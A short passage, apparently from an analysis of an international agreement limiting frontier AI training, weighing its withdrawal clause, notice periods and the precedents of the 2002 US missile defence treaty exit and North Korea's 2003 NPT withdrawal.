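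A member that only wanted to race could use the same clause. A limit on training would leave its chips and data centres in place, so it could exceed the limit as soon as the notice period ended. The other members would have four months to respond, compared with a year under the Paris Agreement. A longer notice period would give them more warning, but a government that saw a real threat from outside might then break the treaty instead of waiting.

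Requiring extraordinary events for withdrawal would not help much, because each government decides for itself what counts. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave its missile defence treaty with Russia, citing the danger of attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea used one in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal. Finke would include the clause only because some country outside the agreement might be able to build frontier AI, and would leave it out if every such country joined.
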